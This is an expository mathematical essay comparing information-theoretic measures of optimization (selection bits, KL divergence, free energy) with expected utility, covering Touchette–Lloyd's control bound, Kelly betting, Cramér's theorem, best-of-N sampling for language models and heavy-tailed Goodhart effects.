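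Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, describe the two parts as processes on different time scales. An agent slowly learns a good default over many situations, then quickly adapts it to each one. In their simulations, with five environments and ten possible actions, the agent adjusted its default slightly after each action. The default converged to the one the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds, though more slowly for higher β. Agents with a low β learned defaults concentrated on a few actions that do well in most environments, because a low β limits how much information they can use to tell the environments apart.

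The rate also depends on the surroundings. A thermostat in a room whose temperature never changes has a rate of zero, even though it would respond if the room cooled. The mutual information reflects only the variation that occurs, so it can underestimate how responsive a system would be elsewhere.

The identity limits how many selection bits an agent can score. Suppose that, after each observation, the agent is certain to pick an action from some target set, and that a default action falls in this set with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Any distribution confined to such a set diverges from the default by at least k bits. Averaging over observations shows that the agent's selection bits can't exceed the sum of its rate and its built-in bits. It would follow that each observed bit can add at most one selection bit only if the built-in bits were equally useful with and without the observation.

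### How many selection bits can one observed bit buy?

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization an agent can gain from one bit of observation, and conjectured that it can gain at most one. He measured optimization by how much information the outcome gives about the agent's randomly assigned goal, so an agent scores highly if it can bring about many different outcomes on demand.

The conjecture holds in a simple case. An agent can flip a hidden bit or leave it alone, and the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. Without looking, the agent can't affect the odds of the final value. If it looks first, it can produce whichever value it was asked for, so observing one bit gives it one bit of control.

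The conjecture is false in general, because the world may contain locks. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) gives a counterexample. If the first part of the agent's action matches a secret key, the world copies the rest of the action into the target. Bank passwords and safe combinations work this way in real life.

For example, suppose the target is an initially random row of a million binary digits, and the key is a single binary digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent wants one particular row and considers all others equally bad. Its action consists of a guess at the key and a million-digit message, and a wrong guess leaves the row unchanged. If the default is a random action, the desired row has probability 2^(-1,000,000), so getting it scores a million selection bits.

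An agent that sees the key always gets this row, while one that can't see it sends the same message with a guess at the key, gets the row half the time, and averages half a million bits. One bit of observation therefore adds half a million bits of selection. A longer message would make the gain larger, so the gain has no upper limit.

The divergence identity shows where these bits came from. The agent that sees the key has a rate of 1 bit, because its guess varies with the key, and a million built-in bits, because it always sends the same message. The agent that can't see the key has the same message built in, but half the time the message has no effect. The observation only ensured that the million bits, which were already built in, reached the target.

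The difference grows with the length of the key. With a 50-digit key, an agent that can't see it succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ tries and averages about a billionth of a bit of selection. An agent that sees the key averages a million bits, or 20,000 for each digit it observes.

The limit of one bit gained per bit observed still holds if we instead measure the logarithm of the probability of success. A blind agent, which observes nothing, can imitate any agent that observes n binary digits by guessing the digits at random and acting as if the guess were true. The guess is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the blind agent succeeds at least 2⁻ⁿ times as often. Observing n digits can therefore multiply the best achievable chance of success by at most 2ⁿ, which is n bits on a logarithmic scale. The 50-digit key reaches this limit almost exactly, by raising the chance from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1. Average selection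 bits can grow much faster because they weight each success by how improbable the target was, and here that weight is a million.

One objection to the counterexample is that most of the world isn't a lock. dr s accepts part of this objection and asks what else has to be true for a small key to have a large effect. In dr s's model, the world is a string of binary digits that changes in steps. The steps are reversible, like the laws of physics at small scales, so nothing can erase information. A lock in this world compares two digits and, if they are equal, swaps two others. Each swap uses up two "fuel" digits whose values were known in advance. The agent can put the target in order only by moving its disorder elsewhere in the string.

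The agent also needs to know how the lock works. Specifying the position of one digit in a string of a million takes 20 bits. Each basic operation in the model acts on three digits, and a lock that controls a single swap takes three operations, so describing the lock takes 180 bits, compared with one bit for the key. Observing a key takes few bits partly because the rate doesn't count the agent's knowledge of the lock or the lock's existence.

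### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

An older theorem seems at first to rule out such examples. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) proved that each bit a controller measures lets it reduce a system's entropy by at most one bit more than the best control without measurement.

In their setting, a system starts in a random state X, a controller takes an action C, and the two determine the final state X′, possibly with some noise. The controller may be blind, so that C is independent of X, or it may respond to the state. If ΔH is the reduction in entropy, H(X) − H(X′), the theorem is

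ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C),

where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution.

Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a hidden bit that the controller can flip or leave alone. Neither action reduces entropy on its own, so ΔH_blind is zero. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which removes one bit of entropy with one bit of information. Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives the controller a faulty sensor. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, the final state is also wrong 11% of the time, so its entropy is about half a bit. Half a bit of information has removed half a bit of entropy, again the most that the theorem permits.

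The later paper's proof is short. Take all the cases in which the controller chose some particular action c. Within these cases, it behaves exactly like a blind controller that always does c, except that the starting distribution is now that of X given c. So it can't reduce the entropy there by more than ΔH_blind. Averaging over actions gives

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind.

The entropy of X′ is at least its average entropy once we know the action, so H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between X and C.

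The lock example is consistent with the theorem because ΔH_blind is the most entropy a blind controller can remove from any starting distribution, not only the actual one. If the key is certain and the million digits are random, a blind controller with the right guess built in can overwrite the whole row and remove a million bits. ΔH_blind is therefore a million bits, and the theorem's limit for a controller that sees a one-digit key is a million and one. From the actual starting distribution, where the key is random, a blind controller removes only half a million bits. Observing the key lets the controller remove the other half million, and the theorem doesn't limit this difference.

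*Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the result for readers in agent foundations, shows that the theorem would be false if it compared both controllers from the same starting distribution. Its counterexample uses strings of five binary digits. If the action matches the string, the result is 00000. Otherwise, the result is a random string other than 00000. Suppose the starting string is equally likely to be either of two possibilities. A controller that sees which one it is removes the single bit of entropy. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48, so one bit of information makes a difference of 3.48 bits. The actual theorem still holds, because a blind controller that starts from a known string can match it every time, so ΔH_blind is zero.

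When no action can reduce entropy by itself, as with flipping a bit, Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies that each bit of entropy reduction requires at least one bit of information. In other cases, it mainly shows that a controller must have used information if it removes more entropy than ΔH_blind, and its lower bound on how much can be far below the actual amount. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a wrong action leaves the five-digit string unchanged instead of scrambling it, so blind control can remove at most 1 bit. A controller that sees four of the five digits uses 4 bits of information and removes 2.17 bits of entropy, but the theorem implies only that it used at least 1.17 bits of information.

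The theorem also covers only one step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy satisfies the bound. Other strategies may violate it, one reason being that a controller can act on earlier measurements, which are not counted in the sum of the information between each state and the action taken in it.

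Lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean a better result, since a controller can make a system perfectly predictable in a state that nobody wants. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg later extended the theorem to more general convex cost functions. *Proof Explained* asks whether a similar theorem holds for expected utility, which would let us infer from a policy's performance how much information it must have used.

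Suppose the baseline is the largest gain in expected utility that a blind controller can make from any starting distribution. A controller that observes can never beat it, because its gain is the average of what blind controllers would gain from the starting distributions that correspond to its different actions. Copying Touchette and Lloyd's proof therefore doesn't help, but rate-distortion theory already provides another approach. For a known utility function and a known distribution of states, Genewein and Braun's rate–utility curve gives the lowest information rate needed to reach each level of expected utility. For example, matching a fair coin 89% of the time takes at least half a bit per toss, whatever the method. The curve lets us compare policies from the actual starting distribution, which Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't allow, but it has to be worked out anew for each utility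 function.

### Kelly betting, where a bit has a fixed value

In most of these examples, the value of a bit depends on the problem and on how many bits the agent already has. Repeated betting is an exception. John Kelly showed this in 1956, and *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) makes his result the core of a general theory of goal-directed agents.

A bettor divides all their wealth among the possible results of a race, and reinvests everything in the next one. Let p(x) be the probability that horse x wins and b(x) the fraction of wealth the bettor puts on it. The bookmaker pays 1/r(x) for each unit staked on the winner, where the r(x) add up to one, so the bookmaker takes no cut. Wealth is then multiplied by b(x)/r(x) in each race. Over many races, it grows at the average rate

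G = Σ p(x) log(b(x)/r(x)).

The growth rate is the expected utility gain per race for a bettor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. The best bets are b(x) = p(x), whatever the odds, and they give a growth rate of D(p||r). A bettor who knows no more than the odds already reflect can't grow their wealth.

Now suppose the bettor sees a signal y before each race. The best bets become p(x|y), and the growth rate rises to the average of log(p(x|y)/r(x)). When we subtract the old growth rate, the odds cancel and leave

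Σ p(x,y) log(p(x|y)/p(x)) = I(X;Y).

The gain in growth rate is exactly the mutual information between the race and the signal.

With even-money bets on a fair coin and a signal that is right 89% of the time, the bettor puts 89% of their wealth on the side the signal indicates and 11% on the other. Their wealth grows by half a bit per toss, so in the long run it doubles every two tosses. A signal that is always right would double it on every toss. The second half bit of information therefore adds as much to the growth rate as the first, whereas for the agent that only had to match the coin, the second half bit improved the result less than a third as much as the first.

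The divergence identity also applies here, with the odds as the default. The bettor's total growth rate is the mutual information plus D(p||r). The D(p||r) term is the gain from knowing the true probabilities when the bookmaker doesn't. If the coin lands heads three times in four and the bookmaker still offers even money, a bettor who always puts three quarters of their wealth on heads gains 0.19 bits per toss without observing anything about the toss beforehand. Seeing every result in advance would add 0.81 bits, for a total of 1.

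These figures assume that the bettor knows how reliable the signal is. Qian shows that mistaken beliefs reduce the growth rate by the divergence of the true probabilities from the believed ones. If the signal is right 89% of the time but the bettor believes it is right 99% of the time, the bettor gets only about half of the possible growth. If the bettor believes it is right 99.9% of the time, the growth rate is negative, at about −0.1 bits per toss, even though the signal is equally informative in both cases.

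Qian concludes that an agent can't create value faster than it can perceive the world. Kelly's bettor reaches this limit exactly, but the result depends on logarithmic utility. Somebody who cares only about expected wealth after ten tosses should bet everything on the signal's side each time. Their expected wealth is then about 319 times their starting wealth, against about 116 times with Kelly's bets, but they have a 69% chance of going bankrupt. Qian derives the logarithm from assumptions about compounding and scale, and excludes goals with thresholds from the theory. The world-saving switch has such a goal. If an agent doesn't know which setting is "saved", observing one bit before it chooses raises its chance of success from a half to certainty. That bit is worth half the difference in utility between a saved world and a destroyed one.

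## When do selection bits and utility-based measures agree?

Selection bits depend only on how outcomes rank, so they can agree with a utility-based measure only when the problem ties rank to utility. The two measures agree exactly for goals that an agent either meets or misses, and for one particular distribution of utility. They agree approximately when the result is an average over many independent parts. Garrabrant's measure, the least divergence L(c) that gives an expected utility of c, is the easiest to compare with selection bits because it is also in bits.

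### What a guarantee costs

Suppose an agent wants to be sure of a utility of at least c. Let A be the set of outcomes that are this good, and p(A) their total default probability. The agent can rule out everything else and leave the proportions within A unchanged. Each outcome in A then goes from p(x) to p(x)/p(A), so every ratio in the divergence equals 1/p(A). Writing p_A for the restricted distribution, we get

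D(p_A||p) = −log p(A).

The right-hand side is the number of selection bits for reaching c. For example, ruling out the four worst of the eight outcomes moves the distribution by 1 bit, and the worst remaining outcome, outcome 4, also scores 1 bit.

No other guarantee is cheaper. If r is any distribution that gives A probability one, then

D(r||p) = −log p(A) + D(r||p_A),

and the last term is never negative. So selection bits measure the least divergence that makes a utility of at least c certain, while Garrabrant's measure is the least divergence that makes c the average. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, uses this identity to prove several classical theorems about rare events.

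### An average is cheaper than a guarantee

An agent that always gets at least c also averages at least c. The least divergence for an average of c therefore can't exceed the selection bits for reaching c:

L(c) ≤ −log p(A), or equivalently p(A) ≤ exp(−L(c)) with L in nats.

The second form is the Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability of a rare event, and it can be proved directly. For any β ≥ 0, exp(β(u − c)) is at least 1 on A and positive elsewhere, so its default average, Z(β) exp(−βc), is at least p(A). Minimizing this average over β gives exp(−L(c)), by the Legendre transform formula for L. Grendar and Grendar describe the same link in *Chernoff's bound forms*, where the logarithm of the bound is the relative entropy of the tilted distribution with mean c.

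In the eight-outcome example, the two numbers are far apart for modest targets and meet at the top:

| Target utility c | Selection bits for reaching c | Least divergence for an average of c (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |

Guaranteeing at least 4 takes 1 bit, while an average of 4 needs only 0.03 bits. We can divide the 0.97-bit difference into two parts, using the earlier division of an agent's divergence into useful and wasted change. The guarantee raises the mean beyond 4 to 5.5, which accounts for 0.57 bits. The remaining 0.40 bits are waste, since a tilted distribution would reach a mean of 5.5 without them.

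### Goals that are met or missed

Both parts of the difference disappear when c is the highest possible utility. An agent guaranteed the maximum can't exceed it, and the only way to average the maximum is to get it every time. If a goal can only be met or missed, the maximum is the only target worth aiming for, so securing the goal takes the same number of bits by either measure. For example, setting the world-saving switch takes 1 bit, and opening a safe with a 50-digit binary combination takes 50.

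By the split above, the two numbers agree exactly for other targets only if the default already guarantees c, in which case both are zero. If c is above the default mean but below the maximum, the tilted distribution with mean c gives some probability to every outcome the default allows, including those worse than c. It therefore differs from p_A, which has a higher divergence. If c is at or below the default mean, the least divergence is zero, but guaranteeing c still requires a positive divergence.

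For the measures to agree, the agent must also be certain to succeed. An agent that saves the world three times in four averages 0.75 selection bits, while the least divergence, found earlier, is 0.19 bits. The average rises in proportion to the chance of success, but the divergence rises slowly at first and then steeply.

### When every extra unit of utility is equally rare

Average selection bits can rank agents in the same order as expected utility. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and wins one unit of utility for each head. The chance of at least k heads is 2⁻ᵏ, so a run of k heads scores k bits. An agent that can influence the coin and averages five heads also averages five bits, whether it gets five heads every time or alternates between none and ten.

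The continuous version of this is an exponential distribution. If the default probability of a utility of at least x is exp(−x/θ), where θ is the default mean, then x scores x/θ nats. The average score of an agent with achieved distribution q is

EU(q)/θ.

Average selection bits and expected utility then rank all agents identically, including those that take risks. An agent that changes nothing still scores 1 nat. If we subtract this nat, the score becomes

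(EU(q) − EU(p))/θ,

which is the expected utility gain divided by a scale. For an exponential distribution, θ is also the standard deviation, so this is the gain in standard deviations of the default. It has the form that *Optimisation Measures* derived from its six conditions. Selection bits fail some of those conditions in general because the conditions have to hold for every default and every utility function.

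Suppose, for example, that the share of people with at least w dollars falls in proportion to 1/w² above some minimum. Each doubling of wealth then leaves a quarter as many people, so it adds 2 bits. For somebody who values the logarithm of wealth, as Kelly's bettor does, each doubling also adds the same amount of utility, so the two measures agree. They disagree for somebody who values dollars themselves, because each doubling then adds twice as much utility as the one before.

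### Selection bits are a utility function

The exponential case is a special case of a more general fact, which the next steps derive. For a fixed default, selection bits give each outcome a number:

v(x) = −log P(an outcome at least as good as x), with P computed from p.

Averaging these numbers over q gives an expected utility with v as the utility function. An agent that maximizes its average selection bits is therefore an ordinary expected-utility maximizer whose utility for each result is the logarithm of how rare that result is. In the eight-outcome example, such an agent would be right to prefer the coin toss between outcomes 0 and 7 to a certain outcome 5, because the coin toss averages more bits.

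By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, average selection bits and expected utility rank all distributions the same way only if u = a × v + b for some positive a. For continuous utilities, this means that utility is exponentially distributed above some minimum.

The function v also changes with the default, which a person's utility function has no reason to do. If the default gives outcome 7 probability 1/2 and splits the rest equally among the other seven outcomes, outcome 7 scores 1 bit and outcome 5 scores 0.64. The coin toss then averages 0.5 bits, less than the certain outcome. The ranking by bits has reversed, although the two actions and the agent's preferences have not changed.

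Since v is a utility function, we can also ask for the least divergence that gives an average score of m nats. As noted earlier, the default probability t of doing at least as well as the outcome obtained is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when utility is continuous. For β below 1, this gives

Z(β) = ∫₀¹ t^(−β) dt = 1/(1 − β).

The least divergence is then the maximum of βm + ln(1 − β). The maximum is at β = 1 − 1/m, which gives

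D(q||p) ≥ m − 1 − ln m, for every m ≥ 1.

With discrete outcomes, low values of t are less likely, so Z(β) is at most 1/(1 − β) and the bound still holds. In bits, an average score of b requires a divergence of at least about b − log₂ b − 0.91 when b is above 1.44. An average of 10 bits requires at least 5.8 bits of divergence, an average of 20 requires 14.8, and an average of 100 requires 92.4.

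An agent with a high average score must therefore have nearly as much divergence. The earlier agent that couldn't see the one-digit key averaged half a million selection bits by succeeding half the time. Its divergence is 499,999 bits, and by the bound, no agent could get the same average with less than about 499,980. However, an agent can change the distribution a great deal and still score nothing.

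### Many copies of a problem

When we apply selection bits to the total utility over many copies of a problem, they depend on the sizes of the utilities, not just on the ranking of single outcomes. Suppose the agent faces the eight-outcome problem twice and cares about the sum. Getting 5 both times is better than getting 0 and 7, because 10 is more than 7. If outcome 7 were worth 100, getting 0 and 7 would be better, although the ranking of single outcomes would stay the same.

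Cramér's theorem, named after the mathematician Harald Cramér, gives the result for a large number of copies. Take n independent copies of a problem, each with default p, and a target c for the average utility that lies above the default mean. As n grows,

−(1/n) log P(average utility ≥ c) → L(c).

As the number of copies grows, the selection bits per copy approach the least divergence for a single copy. In the eight-outcome example, requiring an average utility of at least 5.5 takes 2 bits per copy with one copy, 1.34 with two, and 0.60 in the limit.

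Yu's proof uses the information cost of a guarantee in both directions. To show that the bits per copy can't be lower than L(c), the proof restricts the default for all n copies to the cases where the average is at least c. The divergence of this restricted distribution equals the selection bits, and it is at least the sum of the divergences of the separate copies, because the copies were independent by default and any dependence between them only adds to the total. By symmetry, the copies all have the same distribution, with a mean of at least c, so each copy's divergence is at least L(c). This lower bound holds for every n.

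To show that the selection bits per copy can't stay above L(c) as n grows, we can draw each copy independently from a tilted distribution with a mean slightly above c. The divergence per copy is then slightly above L(c), and by the law of large numbers, the average almost always exceeds c when n is large. Excluding the rare failures guarantees that the average exceeds c and hardly changes the divergence per copy. Any distribution with this guarantee has a divergence at least as large as the selection bits, so for large n the selection bits per copy are at most slightly above L(c).

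This also connects Yudkowsky's score with Garrabrant's measure, although the connection doesn't appear on the pages of either proposal. If an agent produces the distribution q on every copy independently, its average utility over many copies will be close to EU(q). Its selection bits per copy therefore approach L(EU(q)), which is Garrabrant's measure of q. When EU(q) is at or below the default mean, the bits per copy approach zero.

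Scoring the total instead of each round removes some of the earlier problems with selection bits. Over a hundred rounds of the eight-outcome example, an idle process collects about 109 bits if we score every round separately, but averages at most 1.44 bits if we score only the total. An agent that always gets outcome 5 scores at least 32 bits on the total, while one that tosses a coin between outcomes 0 and 7 in each round scores close to zero per round. Scoring the total therefore correctly ranks the first agent higher, whereas separate scoring put the coin tosser slightly ahead.

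### Seventy-five percent heads

Coin flips show how quickly the two measures converge. Let heads be worth 1 and tails 0, with a fair coin as the default and an average of 0.75 as the target. The least divergence is 1 − H(0.75) = 0.189 bits per flip, where H is the entropy of a coin with that chance of heads. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) states the Chernoff bound for coins in this form, so the chance of at least 75% heads in n flips is never more than 2^(−0.189n). The exact figures, computed here except for an approximation in the row for 1,000 flips, are:

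| Flips | Chance of at least 75% heads | Selection bits per flip | Chance of heads on each flip, given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 in 16 | 0.420 | 80% |
| 20 | 1 in 48 | 0.280 | 76.8% |
| 100 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.218 | 75.5% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁵⁸ | 0.193 | 75.05% |
| No limit | → 0 | 0.189 | 75% |

The agreement is only per flip. For 100 flips, the target takes 21.8 selection bits in total, 2.9 more than 100 times the least divergence. For 1,000 flips, the excess is about 4.5 bits. Yu gives a sharper version of Cramér's theorem, which in this example gives an excess of about ½ log₂(πn/6) bits for n flips. Doubling the number of flips therefore adds half a bit, so the excess grows without limit but becomes a negligible share of the total.

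### What each copy looks like after selection

The last column of the table illustrates the Gibbs conditioning principle. If we select hard on the average of many independent copies, the distribution of each copy approaches the tilted distribution with the required mean. *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) explains that the same limit holds if we learn that the average exactly equals the target.

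In the eight-outcome example, guaranteeing at least 4 in a single round removes outcomes 0 to 3 and raises the mean to 5.5. Requiring an average of at least 5.5 over many rounds also raises the mean to 5.5, but leaves every outcome possible in each round. The probability of outcome 7 is then about 38%, and the probability of outcome 0 is about 1.5%. Accepting or rejecting whole batches by their average can therefore produce a tilted distribution, even without an agent that weighs utility against information in each round.

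Yu's proof follows from the same reasoning. The divergence of each copy from the default lies between L(c) and the selection bits per copy. Since the selection bits per copy approach L(c), the divergence does too. Only distributions close to the tilted one can have a mean of at least c and a divergence this close to L(c).

The batch as a whole still differs from independent tilted copies. A coin with a 75% chance of heads gives fewer than 75 heads in 100 flips about 45% of the time, which never happens in a selected batch. The divergence between the two distributions over whole batches is 2.2 bits, or about 0.02 bits per flip.

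The copies don't have to be identical, but the total must not depend mostly on a few of them. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) proves a version for parts with different distributions and describes a case where the principle fails. Suppose the parts are normally distributed with variances 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. Tilting shifts the first part's mean and leaves its variance at 1. Learning the exact total reduces that variance to 1/2, because the first part accounts for half of the total's variance. Adding more parts doesn't remove this difference, since the later ones hardly vary.

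### Picking the best of many tries

A simple way to select, called best-of-N, is to draw N results from the default and keep the best. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with the tilted distribution for language models, taking the original model as the default and the reward as the utility.

Best-of-N has a divergence of at most ln N nats from the default distribution. Yang and colleagues assume that tokens are independent under the default distribution and that a text's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. They then let N grow exponentially with the length of the text, so that ln N is a fixed number of nats per token. In the limit, best-of-N has the same reward per token as the tilted distribution with that divergence, and the divergence per token between the two methods goes to zero. These results follow from Cramér's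 theorem and the Gibbs principle, because the best of N texts typically ranks around the top 1/N of the default distribution.

In real text, tokens depend on each other. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves the same result when each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, as long as the reward is still a sum of local terms. A reward for whether a whole proof is correct doesn't qualify, because one wrong step can make the rest worthless.

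If utility is continuous, best-of-N exactly equals a tilted distribution for a single result only if the shortfall from the best possible utility has an exponential distribution under the default. Let F be the default probability of doing no better than a given outcome. Best-of-N multiplies the default probability of that outcome by N × F^(N−1), whereas tilting multiplies it by a constant times exp(βu). These factors match only if ln F rises linearly with utility, which means that the shortfall is exponential. For example, if the default draws y uniformly between 0 and 1 and the utility is ln y, the two methods give the same distribution for every N.

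This condition mirrors the earlier one for selection bits to be proportional to utility, which required the excess over the worst utility to have an exponential distribution. No default can meet both, because the earlier condition needs utilities with no upper limit and this one needs a highest utility. So even when picking the best of N is the most efficient way to raise expected utility, the selection bits of its results are not proportional to their utility.

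## When do they come apart?

Selection bits and expected utility give different measures of optimization when the upper tail of utility under the default, the part that covers very good outcomes, is thinner or thicker than an exponential tail. An agent can accumulate many bits for very little extra utility if the tail is thin, and can gain a huge amount of expected utility while hardly changing the distribution if the tail is thick. We can measure these effects by calculating, for each tail shape, how much expected utility an agent can gain when its distribution diverges from the default by at most K nats.

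### How much K nats can buy

An agent's free energy is at most (1/β) ln Z(β), so its expected utility is at most this amount plus its information penalty, D(q||p)/β. If we measure utility from the default mean, this becomes a limit on the gain:

EU(q) − EU(p) ≤ (1/β) [D(q||p) + ln Z₀(β)] for every β > 0,

where Z₀(β) is the average of exp(β(u − EU(p))) under the default. This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, proves in much the same way. Each β gives a ceiling on what K nats can buy, and the lowest of these ceilings is the true limit.

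Suppose first that utilities are bounded, with a distance R between the worst and the best. A standard result called Hoeffding's lemma says that ln Z₀(β) is then at most β²R²/8. The ceiling K/β + βR²/8 is lowest at β = √(8K)/R, which gives

gain ≤ R√(K/2).

The gain also can't exceed the distance from the default mean to the best outcome, so beyond some point a larger budget adds almost nothing.

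For a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, ln Z₀(β) is exactly β²σ²/2. The lowest ceiling is

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

An agent can reach this limit, because tilting a normal distribution shifts it towards higher values without changing its width. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) applies the same limit to every default whose ln Z₀(β) never exceeds β²σ²/2, and points out that a better algorithm cannot break it.

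For an exponential distribution, reaching m times the default mean takes m − 1 − ln m nats, as the last section showed. The default mean equals the default standard deviation, so a gain of g standard deviations takes g − ln(1 + g) nats. Because ln(1 + g) grows much more slowly than g, the gain is roughly proportional to K when K is large.

A power law, in which the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to some power of 1/x, sets no limit at all. The table compares the four shapes, with a fair coin toss between two values as the bounded case:

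| Utility under the default | Limit on the gain | 0.01 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (R = 2σ) | R√(K/2), and at most σ | 0.14σ | 1σ | 1σ |
| Normal | σ√(2K) | 0.14σ | 1.41σ | 4.47σ |
| Exponential | roughly linear in K | 0.15σ | 2.15σ | 12.6σ |
| Power law | none | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The first three rows nearly agree for the smallest budget. When β is small, ln Z₀(β) is close to β²σ²/2 for any default without a heavy tail, so the gain is close to σ√(2K). In the eight-outcome example, σ is 2.29, and this formula gives a gain of 1.66 units of utility for 0.38 bits, compared with an exact gain of 1.62. The shape of the tail therefore matters mainly when an agent optimizes strongly, unless the default follows something like a power law.

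Financial risk managers apply the same curve to losses and call it entropic value-at-risk. At 95% confidence, it is the highest average loss under any distribution within ln 20 (about 3 nats) of the one they expect. For losses with an exponential distribution, this is 5.7 times the expected loss. In *Properties of the Entropic Risk Measure EVaR in Relation to Selected Distributions*, Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024) derive exact formulas for this and several other distributions. They also warn that the measure doesn't work when the average of exp(βu) is infinite, as it is for power laws.

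### Normal utilities

When the default distribution is normal, we can compare three numbers for each target. The first is the smallest divergence that raises the mean to the target, which tilting achieves. The second is the divergence of an agent that reaches the same mean by accepting only results above a cutoff (threshold selection). The third is the number of selection bits for a single result at the target.

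| Target above the default mean | Tilting (bits) | Threshold selection (bits) | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.72 | 1.39 | 2.66 |
| 3σ | 6.49 | 8.15 | 9.53 |
| 6σ | 26.0 | 28.5 | 29.9 |

Threshold selection raises the mean by 1σ when it accepts the best 38% of results, which takes almost twice as much divergence as tilting does for the same increase. Selection bits are higher still, because only 16% of default results are at least 1σ above the mean.

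At 6σ, the three numbers are within about 15% of one another. Far out in a normal tail, results become rare so quickly that those above a cutoff barely exceed it, so averaging 6σ differs little from always getting at least 6σ. The absolute difference between the first and last columns still grows, but only with the logarithm of the target.

Both ways of counting bits therefore give similar answers for strong optimization, but neither is proportional to expected utility. Going from a gain of 3σ to 6σ doubles the gain in expected utility but quadruples the minimum divergence needed. Going from 9σ to 10σ takes 9.5 nats, compared with 0.5 nats for the first σ.

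### Power laws

Suppose the default probability of a utility above x is 1/x² for every x above 1. This is a power law with tail exponent 2, and its mean is 2. Outcomes with utility above a million have a default probability of one in a trillion, and their average utility is two million.

Now suppose an agent moves 0.1% of the probability to these outcomes and otherwise leaves all proportions unchanged. Its expected utility rises by 0.001 × 2,000,000, or about 2,000. The divergence is

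0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

With normal utilities, the same 0.02 nats would buy a fifth of a standard deviation.

The agent can gain the same 2,000 units with even less divergence. If it moves only a millionth of the probability, but to outcomes worth more than a billion, the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that an agent can reach any mean with arbitrarily little divergence if the default is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail eventually falls more slowly than any exponential.

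Their proof uses the same construction. The agent gives a total probability of c/t to outcomes above t, which adds at least c to the mean once t is large. The divergence is then roughly

(c/t) × ln(1/P(u > t)).

The logarithm is the selection score for exceeding t, in nats. If the tail is exponential, this score grows in proportion to t, so the divergence doesn't vanish. The score grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy, and the divergence then shrinks to zero as t rises. Kwa and colleagues also show that with a light tail, a fixed budget allows only a finite gain, which goes to zero as the budget does.

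Much of the free-energy account fails under heavy tails. Z(β) is infinite for every positive β, so no tilted distribution exists. An agent that trades utility against information cost has no best plan, because it can always do better by shifting probability to rarer, more valuable outcomes. Garrabrant's measure also fails, because the least divergence needed for any improvement, however large, is zero. Selection bits still give single outcomes finite scores, because they depend only on rank.

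Over many copies of a problem, selection bits per copy still approach the least divergence, but this agreement is also uninformative because the least divergence is now zero. Kwa and colleagues explain that when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme. A high average over many copies can likewise come from an extremely good outcome in a single copy, and the bits needed to select that outcome are negligible when divided among all the copies.

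Strictly speaking, a default over finitely many outcomes can't have a heavy tail, since one of the outcomes is the best. But the example still works if utilities are bounded. Capping every utility at a billion would reduce the gain of 2,000 by only about one unit. The power law only has to hold far enough out for the agent to exploit it, and whether it does depends on the problem.

### When the rankings reverse

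Average selection bits score each result by the logarithm of its rarity. If the tail of the utility distribution is thinner than exponential, each extra unit of utility adds more bits than the one before, so the average overrates long shots. The average underrates long shots if the tail is thicker than exponential, because each extra unit then adds fewer bits than the one before.

When utility is normally distributed under the default, selection bits can rank one agent above another that has higher expected utility. Suppose one agent always gets a result 1σ above the default mean, which scores 2.66 bits. Another gets a result 6σ above the mean one time in ten and a result at the mean otherwise. The second agent averages 3.89 bits, but its expected gain is only 0.6σ.

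The power law gives the opposite error. The agent that moves 0.1% of the probability to results worth more than a million has an expected utility of about 2,000, but it averages only 1.48 bits, compared with 1.44 for an agent that does nothing. An agent that always gets a result worth 10 averages 6.64 bits. It ranks far higher in selection bits, although its expected utility is 200 times lower.

Selection bits and expected utility still disagree when utilities are bounded, though less dramatically. If the default spreads utility evenly between 0 and 1, a result in the top millionth scores about 20 bits and one in the top trillionth about 40, but the second 20 bits add less than a millionth of a unit of utility. The least divergence disagrees with expected utility in the same way, because near the top, each halving of the average shortfall from the best outcome takes about one more bit.

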